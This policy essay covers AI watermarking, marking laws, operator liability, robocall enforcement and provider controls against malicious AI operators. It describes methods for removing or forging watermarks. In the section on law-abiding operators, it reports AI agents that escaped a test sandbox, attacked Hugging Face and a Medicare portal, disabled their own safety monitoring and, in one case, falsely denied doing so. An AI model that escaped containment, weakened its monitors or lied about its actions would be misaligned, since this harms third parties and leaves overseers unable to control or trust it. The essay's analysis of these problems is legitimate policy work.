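Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. If T is 200 and γ is 0.5, an unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 140 has a z of 5.7. If someone rewords it and the count falls to 110, z drops to 1.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text would exceed about three times in 100,000, so their detector would catch the original and miss the reworded version.

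In one test, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts that were 200 tokens long. Most of the texts it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reproducing memorized text.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short messages. If 70% of the tokens are green, the z-score equals 0.4√T, where T is the number of tokens, and reaches the threshold of 4 only at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. A scam text of 50 tokens would score 2.8. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also flag about one human-written text in 400.

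### What a text mark reveals

Anthropic marks the text of its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method settles some word choices with a key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. The mark shows that Claude was probably involved in a text, but it does not identify the user, their organisation or the conversation, so a deceiver whose text carries the mark remains anonymous.

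A watermark also doesn't show that anyone lied, since honest people use AI to write too. Suppose 5% of emails are scams, and a mail provider finds a watermark in half the scams and a tenth of the honest emails. Only 21% of the marked emails would be scams, so blocking every marked email would mostly stop honest mail.

Honest writers could also find AI marks on work they consider their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate a release that a person drafted. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves very little to mark, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. But a translation carries the full mark, because Claude chooses every word.

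Watermarks are much more useful when the deception lies in hiding that AI made the content. An AI-generated photograph of an explosion that never happened is false evidence, but an AI-written email about a late delivery may be true.

### Who can check for the mark?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published test on a Claude model that Anthropic says it watermarks. The test had worked on a model with a known watermark, but it found nothing on Claude in any of ten configurations. A redesigned test found a pattern, but under the study's plan the verdict was still "inconclusive", because Claude had refused many requests, some kinds more often than others, which could have distorted the result.

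An auditor needs the watermark key or access to the company's own detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its text detector is in private preview for regulators, police, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations. A person who receives a suspicious email can't use it. The European Commission's guidelines say detection tools should be available to people who may be exposed to the content, so this arrangement looks temporary at best. Anthropic says it plans to expand access and that the preview is consistent with the European code of practice it has signed.

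Opening a detector to everyone is risky because adversaries could use it to check whether they had removed a mark.

### Pictures and signed records

An image watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels. Some generators add it to the finished picture, while others build it into the random noise that the picture starts from.

Unlike a watermark, a signed provenance record is a note that the generator attaches to the file to identify the tool that made it. The generator signs the note cryptographically, and anyone with the right software can check the signature against a list of trusted signers. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. Camera makers also use it to record where genuine photographs came from.

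| Mark | Where it is | What it can survive | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | In the choice of words | Copying and light editing | Heavy rewriting, or translation by another tool |
| Image watermark | In the pixels | Loss of the file's metadata | Strong or deliberate changes to the picture |
| Signed record | In the file's metadata | Copying the unchanged file | Screenshots, re-saving and many uploads |

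Signed records are easy to lose by accident. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A checker can use the signature to detect changes to a record, but not to detect that a record has been removed. A company can partly solve this by combining the record with a watermark or a stored fingerprint of the picture, which lets a checker find the lost record.

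### Can a determined person remove any watermark?

In theory, yes, under fairly general conditions. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. They prove that no strong watermark can exist if the person removing it can do two things:

- judge whether a changed output is as good a response to the original request
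- make small random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs

A request such as "write an essay about rivers" has a huge number of good answers. A detector that rarely gives false alarms can flag only a small share of them as watermarked. Someone who can keep moving from one good answer to another will therefore eventually reach an unmarked one, without knowing the key or which watermarking method the company used.

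Zhang and colleagues expect both conditions to become easier to meet as AI improves, since a model that can write a good essay can usually recognise one. The second condition fails if a request has only one good answer, but then the answer can't be watermarked either.

They also tested the argument on three text watermarks. The average detection score (z) fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. These were early methods on a small model, so we can't infer from these figures how well the watermarks in today's products would hold up. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their tool, UnMarker, had removed Google's SynthID image watermark from 79% of test images, a figure that Google disputed.

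The theorem guarantees an unmarked output of equal quality, which need not have the same meaning as the original. This would satisfy a fraudster who needs any convincing product review, but perhaps not someone who needs one exact passage. The theorem also does not predict how many deceivers will make the effort to remove a watermark. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce.

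Removing watermarks probably adds little expense for bulk senders, because they can clean one message and send it a million times. The fraudster in the earlier example earned a thousandth of a cent per message, so paying even a hundredth of a cent to clean each one separately would make the fraud unprofitable. The cost would matter more to someone whose agents write a different reply to each victim, provided that mail companies acted on the watermarks.

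### Generators that never add a mark

People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so they have nothing to remove. In early 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% marked their output adequately and only 8% put a visible label on deepfakes. They point out that many customers want pictures with no sign of AI, so a company that marks its output may lose business.

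Their study came before the European duty applied, and large developers have since done more. Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones, although the mark may be unreliable under some settings for six of them. Google is working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and the voice company ElevenLabs on transparency across platforms, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

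The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the marking duty. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list does not include Midjourney and Stability AI, two well-known makers of image generators, or DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. Companies that offer AI systems in the EU without signing must still meet the legal duty, but they have made no promise about how.

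Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, create a larger gap. Like the disclosure duty, the watermarking duty doesn't cover a model on its own, so it falls on whoever modifies one and builds a private image generator from it.

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues also works in the software that chooses each token, outside the model's parameters, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. A developer can instead try to train a mark into the parameters, which the first draft of the European code suggested for open-weight models, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025). Such a mark would cover people who use the model unmodified, but someone with full access to the parameters can train the model further, which may weaken or erase the mark.

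How much this matters depends on how many deceivers will give up the convenience of a hosted product for an open-weight one.

### Who has to look for the marks?

The EU, China and California all require marks, but they differ in what they ask of the platforms where people see the content.

| Law | In force | What the generator must mark | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio and video | Nothing, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks |
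| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Check for marks and label the content |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video from generators with over a million monthly users | Large platforms must detect and show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, acknowledges that individual marks are fragile. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard. The code therefore generally requires at least two layers, such as a watermark and a signed record. But another law firm, Freshfields, says that one layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Text scams therefore give investigators fewer marks to look for than fake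 pictures do.

Signatories must also forbid customers from stripping metadata from AI-generated content, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Adversaries will ignore that clause, but it gives a developer grounds to close an account.

Europe also requires visible labels. Under Article 50(4), whoever publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the rule for text generally applies only to published text that informs people about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if someone genuinely reviews the text and takes legal responsibility for it. A deceiver can leave the label off, as many political advertisers did in the American midterms, but the file may still contain a machine-readable mark.

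China's approach relies less on the person who posts. If a platform finds a mark in a file's metadata, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. The second rule lets platforms label content from people who remove marks or use unmarked generators. It also risks labelling genuine material, because detecting AI from such traces is more error-prone than looking for a known mark.

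Without such a duty, platforms have often ignored the marks they receive. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many would miss it. The California rule, which takes effect in January, could change this for large platforms.

### Deceivers who leave the mark in place

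All this may overestimate how sophisticated deceivers are. Many of them presumably open a popular app, ask for a picture and post what they get. They may not know that it carries a mark, and they have no reason to remove it if platforms never check for it.

After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a fake photograph of his arrest spread widely online. *WIRED* checked it with Google's SynthID detector, which indicated that someone had made or edited it with Google's AI. The watermark had survived on a picture that was fooling people, but a journalist had to check for it after the picture had spread.

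There seems to be no good estimate of how often misleading content still carries a mark. That rate is the product of several shares. Suppose 60% of deceivers use a generator that adds marks, 90% of those leave the mark alone, and half of the remaining marks survive uploading. Then 27% of misleading items would still carry a mark on the platform. If platforms stopped destroying marks, the figure would double to 54%. But if platforms checked only a tenth of what they received, they would catch 2.7% of misleading items, or 5.4% if all the remaining marks survived uploading.

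With these invented numbers, platforms could do more by preserving and checking existing marks than developers could by making marks harder to remove. Even a mark that nobody could remove would raise the 27% only to 30%. This comparison would change if checking became routine and deceivers adapted. Careless rule-breakers might give up, as many would-be gun criminals apparently did when ready-made kits became harder to buy, or accept the label, while states and well-funded criminals would switch generators.

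A missing watermark would still not show whether a picture is real or fake, because nearly all genuine photographs lack one too. It therefore can't become a warning sign the way a missing sender registration did in Singapore. Consistent labelling could even make unlabelled fakes more believable, just as disclosure rules can help agents that don't disclose.

### Marks on genuine material

An adversary may want to add a watermark instead of removing one. If a detector finds an AI watermark in a genuine photograph of police violence, the officers' defenders can dismiss the photograph as a fake.

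Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that they could forge or remove the text watermarks of leading methods over 80% of the time on average, for less than $50. Keeping the key secret therefore doesn't always protect a text watermark.

A deceiver may not need to forge a mark to make a genuine document look AI-written. Anthropic warns that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A leaked memo that somebody translated with Claude would carry a valid mark, although every fact in it might be true. So a platform should say that AI "made or edited" an item, and a court should treat a mark as a reason to ask for the original.

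Signed records are harder to forge, because the forger needs a signing key that checkers trust. But a signature shows who signed a record, not whether the scene was real. Someone could photograph a fake picture with an untampered camera, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph.

### What a mark adds for an AI agent

Most of what an agent does leaves no watermark. The European Commission's guidelines exempt source code, messages between machines, web requests and browser actions from the marking duty. An agent could therefore open 1,000 accounts, move money between them and negotiate with another company's agent without producing anything the duty covers.

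Watermarking covers an agent's emails to people, but many are too short for the mark to be detected reliably. Anthropic marks text from supported models in its own products and through the programming interface that businesses use to build agents, so those businesses don't have to add a watermark themselves. If an investigator finds the mark in a fraudulent letter, it suggests which AI company to ask for help, much as a signed phone call points to the carrier that put it on the network. But the AI company would need other records to find the customer.

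A cloned voice on a phone call could also carry a watermark. To warn the victim before they pay, the phone or the carrier would have to run a detector during the call. The detector would have to analyze private conversations, most of which involve no fraud.

Marks look more useful in the online marketplace described earlier, where a fraudster's 1,000 agents sell goods that do not exist. The agents need pictures of these goods, and the image generator that made them may have added a mark. The marketplace could check each picture when a seller uploads it, at little cost and without identifying the seller. An AI mark on a photograph of a used bicycle is a good reason to doubt that the bicycle exists. Some honest sellers will only have used AI to tidy up the background, so the marketplace should ask for another photograph before closing a seller's account.

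## Whom does operator liability deter?

Disclosure, registration and watermarking rules require someone to act before any harm occurs, whereas liability rules let operators decide how careful to be and make them pay if their agents hurt someone. A travel company that expects to pay for its booking agent's mistakes has good reason to test the agent, cap its spending and have an employee check unusual orders, even if no regulator has thought of these precautions.

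But the threat of damages deters only people who can pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses what happens when someone can't.

### An operator with $50,000

Suppose an operator has assets w and an agent causes harm h. A court can collect no more than the smaller of the two. If q is the chance that someone catches the operator and makes them pay, the operator expects to pay at most

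q × min(w, h).

An operator with $50,000 in assets that causes $6 million in harm and has a 10% chance of being made to pay would expect to pay $5,000, less than a thousandth of the harm. With $20 million in assets, it would expect to pay $600,000.

| Damages and chance of paying | Operator with $50,000 | Operator with $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million, 10% | $5,000 | $600,000 |
| $12 million, 10% | $5,000 | $1.2 million |
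| $6 million, 20% | $10,000 | $1.2 million |

Doubling the damages makes no difference to the poorer operator, who loses the same $50,000 either way. Only a better chance of collecting damages would deter that operator more. Yet legislators often prefer bigger penalties. For example, the QUIET Act, a bill that the Congressional Research Service describes, would double the maximum fines for certain illegal calls that use AI to impersonate someone.

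The same arithmetic applies to how much care operators take. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of causing this harm in any year, and a part-time human reviewer who costs $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The reviewer would prevent $240,000 of expected harm a year. Hiring the reviewer makes sense for the operator with $20 million, who would save $24,000 in expected payments, but the operator with $50,000 would save only $200 and so won't hire one.

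Courts often hold people liable only if they were careless. This gives operators slightly more reason to hire the reviewer, because those who do owe nothing. In the example, the reviewer pays for itself once an operator has $1 million in assets, compared with $1.25 million if careful operators have to pay too, and both figures are far above $50,000.

Shavell's model is about accidents, but a fraudster profits from the harm and can also keep w low by spending the money or moving it abroad. A solvent company can do something similar by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Werbach's plan to give registered operators limited liability could make this easier, which is a good reason to insist on the plan's top-tier bond.

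The usual answer to people who can't pay is prison, but a prosecutor must first find them and then convince a jury.

### Where the robocall fines went

Robocall enforcement shows how small q can be. Between 2015 and early 2019, the FCC ordered people who broke the telemarketing laws to pay $208.4 million. The government had collected $6,790 of it, about one dollar in every 31,000, according to records that *The Wall Street Journal* obtained and Fox News reported. The FTC had collected about 8% of the $1.5 billion it had sought or won since 2004, but part of that total was court judgments, which are easier to collect than an agency's own orders.

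The FCC cannot sue to collect its fines. It has to refer them to the Justice Department, which often can't find the offenders or has more urgent cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of nine robocall cases that the FCC referred between 2018 and November 2023, the department actively tried to collect in two. A bill in the previous Congress would have let the FCC sue if the department did not act in time. Such a law would make collection more likely, but not from offenders who have no money.

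An FCC fine does little by itself. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the agency may impose fines without a jury because nobody has to pay until the government wins a later jury trial, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains. AT&T and Verizon, the companies in that case, had already paid. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the decision punished them for obeying an order they believed was binding. This is asymmetric compliance, since the two carriers paid before they had to and most robocallers never pay.

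Two official accounts of what the government recovered in 2024 appear to conflict. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) says the government collected nothing that year for violations of the main robocall law, but the Congressional Research Service writes that the Justice Department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho resident.

The second figure is the amount of a court judgment, which the government still has to collect. The Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction* reports that a court ordered Scott Rhodes to pay the full $9,918,000 fine that the FCC had imposed in January 2021. Rhodes appealed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *United States of America v. Scott Rhodes* (2026) in June 2026, more than five years after the FCC imposed the fine.

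In another case from 2024, a phone company that had helped callers make billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty. The government suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

The FCC lists ten robocall cases that it has referred to the Justice Department over unpaid fines, the earliest in August 2018. One is the car-warranty case, in which the fine was almost $300 million.

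Eric Priezkalns, who publishes the telecoms fraud trade website Commsrisk, argues in *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress* that the FCC burdens honest phone companies with new rules because it can't punish the criminals. The record of collecting fines supports his claim that it can't punish them. But the car-warranty calls nearly vanished after the authorities turned to the carriers. Making carriers act can therefore be a sensible response to callers who don't pay their fines, even though it shifts some of the burden to companies that did nothing wrong.

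### The cloned voice of President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with commercial voice-cloning software. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls that displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who was not involved, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024). Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls.

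Within weeks, investigators traced the calls from the carrier Lingo Telecom to its customer, Life Corporation, and then to an affiliated company that had Kramer as a client. Kramer publicly admitted responsibility in late February, after the magician had spoken to reporters. A registry of operators could hardly have added to what the authorities knew about who was behind the calls.

In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was serious. Kramer acknowledged receiving the proposed fine but never answered the accusations. The FCC referred the case to the Justice Department that December.

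New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the law therefore did not apply.

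Three voters also sued Kramer. He did not appear in court, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

Kramer may well have the $22,500, so he is not necessarily judgment-proof for lack of money. If a person refuses to pay, though, the other side has to find and seize assets, which can cost more than a small judgment is worth. In the formula, refusing to pay lowers q instead of w. The chance of catching Kramer turned out to be close to 100%, but the chance of making him pay still looks low.

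### Why the carrier settled

Lingo put at least 3,978 of the calls on the network and signed them with an A grade. It relied on a general promise from Life Corporation, which had been its customer for 16 years.

On 6 February 2024, 16 days after the calls, the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal traffic. It also announced that every other American carrier could refuse all of Lingo's calls if Lingo did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. That would be far worse for a phone company than a fine. In August, Lingo settled with the FCC on the terms set out in *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024).

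| | Steve Kramer | Lingo Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $6 million | $2 million proposed, $1 million agreed |
| Response | Refuses to pay | Agreed to pay in four instalments within a year |
| What else was at stake | Prison, until the jury acquitted | Connections to other carriers, and its licences |
| Required change | Must not make such calls again | New customer checks and stricter signing until August 2027 |

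Under the settlement, Lingo can give an A grade only to calls from numbers it supplied itself. It has to check business customers of its main internet calling product against official records, and it can't accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls. It must report its own breaches within 15 days, and each breach can extend the arrangement by a year. In return, the FCC agreed not to use the case to question whether Lingo was fit to hold a licence.

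The penalty works out at about $250 for each call that Lingo signed, and Lingo probably earned only pennies per call. Lingo, which did not plan the calls, agreed to pay and to change how it works, while the man who planned them has done neither willingly. Life Corporation and its affiliate also settled with the voters in May 2025, according to Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that represented the voters.

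FCC commissioner Nathan Simington wrote that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards" and that the agency had never spelled out what it expected, CyberScoop reported. The new signing rule also hurts honest businesses that call through Lingo from a number supplied by another company, because they can no longer get an A grade, even if the number is theirs.

The threat to cut off a carrier also deters less if the FCC rarely carries it out. Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator at two large carriers, identified 49 phone companies that had reportedly ignored at least 85% of requests to help trace illegal calls. The FCC removed 31 of them from its database, after an average of two years. The other 18 were still in good standing around the start of 2026, according to Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*. A company that can earn money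 for two years before losing its connection has much less reason to behave like Lingo.

### Law-abiding operators cause harm too

Honest operators, like criminals, can run agents that cause serious harm. People who object that criminals ignore rules overlook this when they treat honest operators as bystanders burdened by other people's crimes.

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an OpenAI test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the research group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

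An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. Later that month, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

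OpenAI was the operator in the Hugging Face case because it had set the agents running. It has a known address, a great deal of money and many reasons to stay on good terms with governments, so a rule that only honest operators obey would bind the right party here. Fraudsters would ignore a duty to contain test agents, but the duty is aimed at companies like OpenAI.

For an operator this rich, min(w, h) is h, the full harm. But q may be low, because outsiders may not know whose agent did the damage, and liability can give the operator a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the harm is $6 million. An operator that reports the harm pays all $6 million, while one that stays silent has a 10% chance of being found out and so expects to pay $600,000. To make silence unprofitable, a court would have to add a penalty of at least $54 million for concealment. A solvent company would take that threat seriously,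 but it would not deter an operator with only $50,000. A discount for prompt reporting could achieve part of the same effect with a smaller penalty.

It is also unclear how much of the harm the law would make an operator pay for. Even under California's AB 316, a victim needs a legal claim. American hacking law generally requires a knowing or intentional act, which is hard to show when an agent did something nobody asked for. A negligence claim looks more promising, and would depend on whether the operator had taken reasonable steps to contain its agents.

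The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act does not settle who bears the loss when a registered agent acts without authority. The firm already advises companies to list all their agents, restrict what each can do, and cover security and liability in their supplier contracts. Liability is supposed to work this way on solvent operators, who start taking precautions because their lawyers are worried, before any court has ruled.

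None of this helps the victim of an impostor. Fraud also appears to be the larger financial problem so far, since impostor scams alone cost Americans billions of dollars a year. But a large developer's agents could do more harm as they become more capable, and the developer is best placed to prevent it.

### Compulsory insurance

If operators have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, a law could require them to carry insurance. Victims could then collect from the insurer.

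Insurance can also restore the incentive to take care, if the insurer can see what the operator does. In the example with the human reviewer, $6 million of cover would cost the insurer an average of $30,000 a year for a careless operator and $6,000 for a careful one. An operator who pays $5,000 for the reviewer and $6,000 for the insurance spends $11,000 instead of $30,000, so even the operator with only $50,000 would hire the reviewer.

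If the insurer cannot tell whether an operator has a reviewer, it has to charge every operator the same premium. The operator then saves nothing by being careful, and no longer has the original $50,000 at stake. Compulsory insurance without inspection could therefore make agents more dangerous, even though it ensures that their victims get paid.

Insurers will struggle to set prices at first because they have little data on past losses. A flaw in one popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once, which is harder to insure against than unrelated accidents.

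A fraudster won't buy insurance unless a gatekeeper asks for proof of it. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might pay nothing to the victims of a scam. Requiring insurance is mainly useful against careless operators.

A $6,000 premium could easily exceed what an agent is worth to a freelancer. It would also make no sense for someone whose agent only orders groceries, because that agent could not realistically do $6 million of damage. At the same odds, $10,000 of cover for a careful operator would cost about $10 a year plus the insurer's expenses. Minimum cover should therefore depend on what the agent can spend or access. People who assemble their own agents from open-source parts might still have trouble finding an insurer, because nobody has inspected their particular combination. Developers who only publish code would not need a policy if the duty to insure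 applied only to operators.

### Bonds

A bond avoids the collection problem by setting money aside before any harm occurs. Two bills in Congress would apply this idea to phone companies. H.R. 6152 would let the FCC require a bond of up to $100,000 before a company could enter the Robocall Mitigation Database. The Senate version, S. 2666, would make a $100,000 bond mandatory. By May 2026 Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls in this session, and both bills will lapse in early January unless they pass.

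If a fraudulent company carried 10 million illegal calls and then lost its bond, the bond would cost it one cent per call, for a total of a thousand times the $100 filing fee. At 5 billion calls, the cost would fall to 0.002 cents per call. A bond therefore works best when the authorities catch offenders quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the Senate bill expect this financial pressure to work better than trying to outpace scammers with technology.

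An honest company would lose only the interest, about $5,000 a year at 5%. For a rural carrier with 2,000 customers, that is $2.50 per customer. If all of the nearly 11,000 companies in the database had to post a bond, together they would lose at most $55 million a year. The Research Service warns that small carriers might have to take the money from network upgrades they need for call signing. Lower bonds for carriers with little traffic and no history of illegal calls would reduce that problem.

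Bonds are harder on individual operators of AI agents, because a student, for example, may not have even $1,000 to set aside. Exempting people who run only one or two agents would solve this. The exemption would also cover a criminal who targets specific victims and needs only one good agent, but that criminal could afford the bond anyway.

### Making developers or hosts pay

The law could also hold someone richer than the operator liable. In the New Hampshire case, the company that sold the voice-cloning software earned very little from the recording. If it had been liable for millions of dollars in damages, it would have had a strong reason to block clones of a president's voice, though it might also have blocked satire.

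A company that sells access to a model can add the expected damages to its price and watch for abuse. It will probably also turn away some honest customers who look risky, as banks do under money laundering rules. Most of those customers would be small operators, because investigating someone who spends $20 a month is rarely worth a large company's time.

Open-source developers who give their software away can't pass the cost of liability on through its price, and they usually can't see who runs it. A volunteer with $50,000 in assets is as judgment-proof as the operator in the first example, so victims would gain very little by suing. But the volunteer earns nothing from the software, so even an expected cost of $5,000 could be reason enough to stop publishing it, and fraudsters would still have the copies they had already obtained.

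Hosts are in between. Hugging Face, the victim in July, also lets developers share models for others to download. It could remove a model after a specific warning, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. A host of that size could manage liability for ignoring such a warning. If a host were liable for every harm involving a model it had ever carried, the safe course would be to carry only models from large companies that could repay it, and small developers would lose their main way of reaching users.

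## Can model, cloud and payment providers shut out malicious operators?

Liability gives providers a reason to turn away risky customers, but refusing service hinders adversaries only if they can't easily get the same service elsewhere. A malicious operator needs a capable model, computing power to run it, accounts or phone numbers to reach victims, and usually a way to be paid. The time estimates for models and computing power in this table are rough.

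| Need | How concentrated supply is | Time to replace | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the strongest models | A few American companies | Months, until an open-weight model catches up | Stolen or resold access |
| An adequate model | Hardly at all, since anyone can copy an open-weight model | Hours | Other open-weight models |
| Computing power | A few very large cloud companies and many small ones | Hours | The operator's own machines, hijacked cloud accounts |
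| Accounts and phone numbers | Many sellers in many countries | Minutes | Foreign numbers, stolen accounts |
| A way to be paid | Few banks for risky shops, many for personal accounts | Days or weeks for a merchant account | Money mules, cryptocurrency |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their customers

Anthropic began asking some consumers for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the request can appear when someone tries to use certain features or during a routine check. The customer must have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to hand. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

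Both companies are much stricter about cybersecurity, where the same skill can find a flaw to fix or to exploit. OpenAI limits its general GPT-6 Astra model to reviewing and patching code, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that the company released GPT-6 Cyber in November to selected customers of its vetted Daybreak programme. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, but professionals can apply for one of three tiers of wider access, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). 정's Korean report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (2026) describes who qualifies for each tier.

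| Who is asking | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Code review and patching | Most cyber work blocked |
| Vetted defenders | Early Astra access through Daybreak Blue | Running security centres and analysing flaws |
| Vetted professionals who test defences by attacking them | Daybreak Red, which includes GPT-6 Cyber for some customers | Simulated attacks, except work that could cause mass damage |
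| Testers and defenders of critical infrastructure | Their own group within Daybreak Red | Special access; new applicants vetted jointly with the US government |

Verified accounts are attractive targets for theft. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced that individuals using the company's most permissive models would need phishing-resistant logins. GPT-6 Cyber adds a default restriction that blocks requests from customers' software unless they come from approved networks. These controls would make a stolen password much less useful to a criminal.

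These tiers restrict hacking, but most fraud needs only ordinary skills. A romance scammer wants a model that writes warmly and remembers personal details such as birthdays, and no company could block that without ruining its product. To catch such fraud, a provider has to notice a pattern across many innocent-looking conversations.

### Detection, bans and new accounts

Providers do catch offenders, though sometimes late. *No Attacker, No Provider* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts how one criminal used Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 to break into and extort 17 organisations over roughly three months, with some ransom demands exceeding $500,000. Anthropic disrupted the operation only after much of the harm had occurred. The cost of a new account would be trivial compared with such demands, so the main benefit of a ban is the time the criminal loses.

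Identity checks would matter more to someone who needs many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell its services in China, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It said the accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. One American phone verification per account, at $0.26 each, would have added about $6,200 to the usage fees, or 0.04 cents per exchange. Requiring a passport and a selfie for every account would have made the operation far more expensive, but would also have burdened every honest customer.

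There seem to be no public figures on how many banned customers come back, which would be the best measure of what a ban achieves. The companies' threat reports cover only people who used their models and got caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other providers. The law firm adds that Anthropic found AI raising low-skilled attackers to the level of far more capable ones. A hosted provider probably has a better chance of stopping these low-skilled attackers than the sophisticated ones.

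### Open-weight models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software uses a model.) An open-weight model has no provider that can ban the attacker. A reseller does depend on a provider, but stands between that provider and the attacker.

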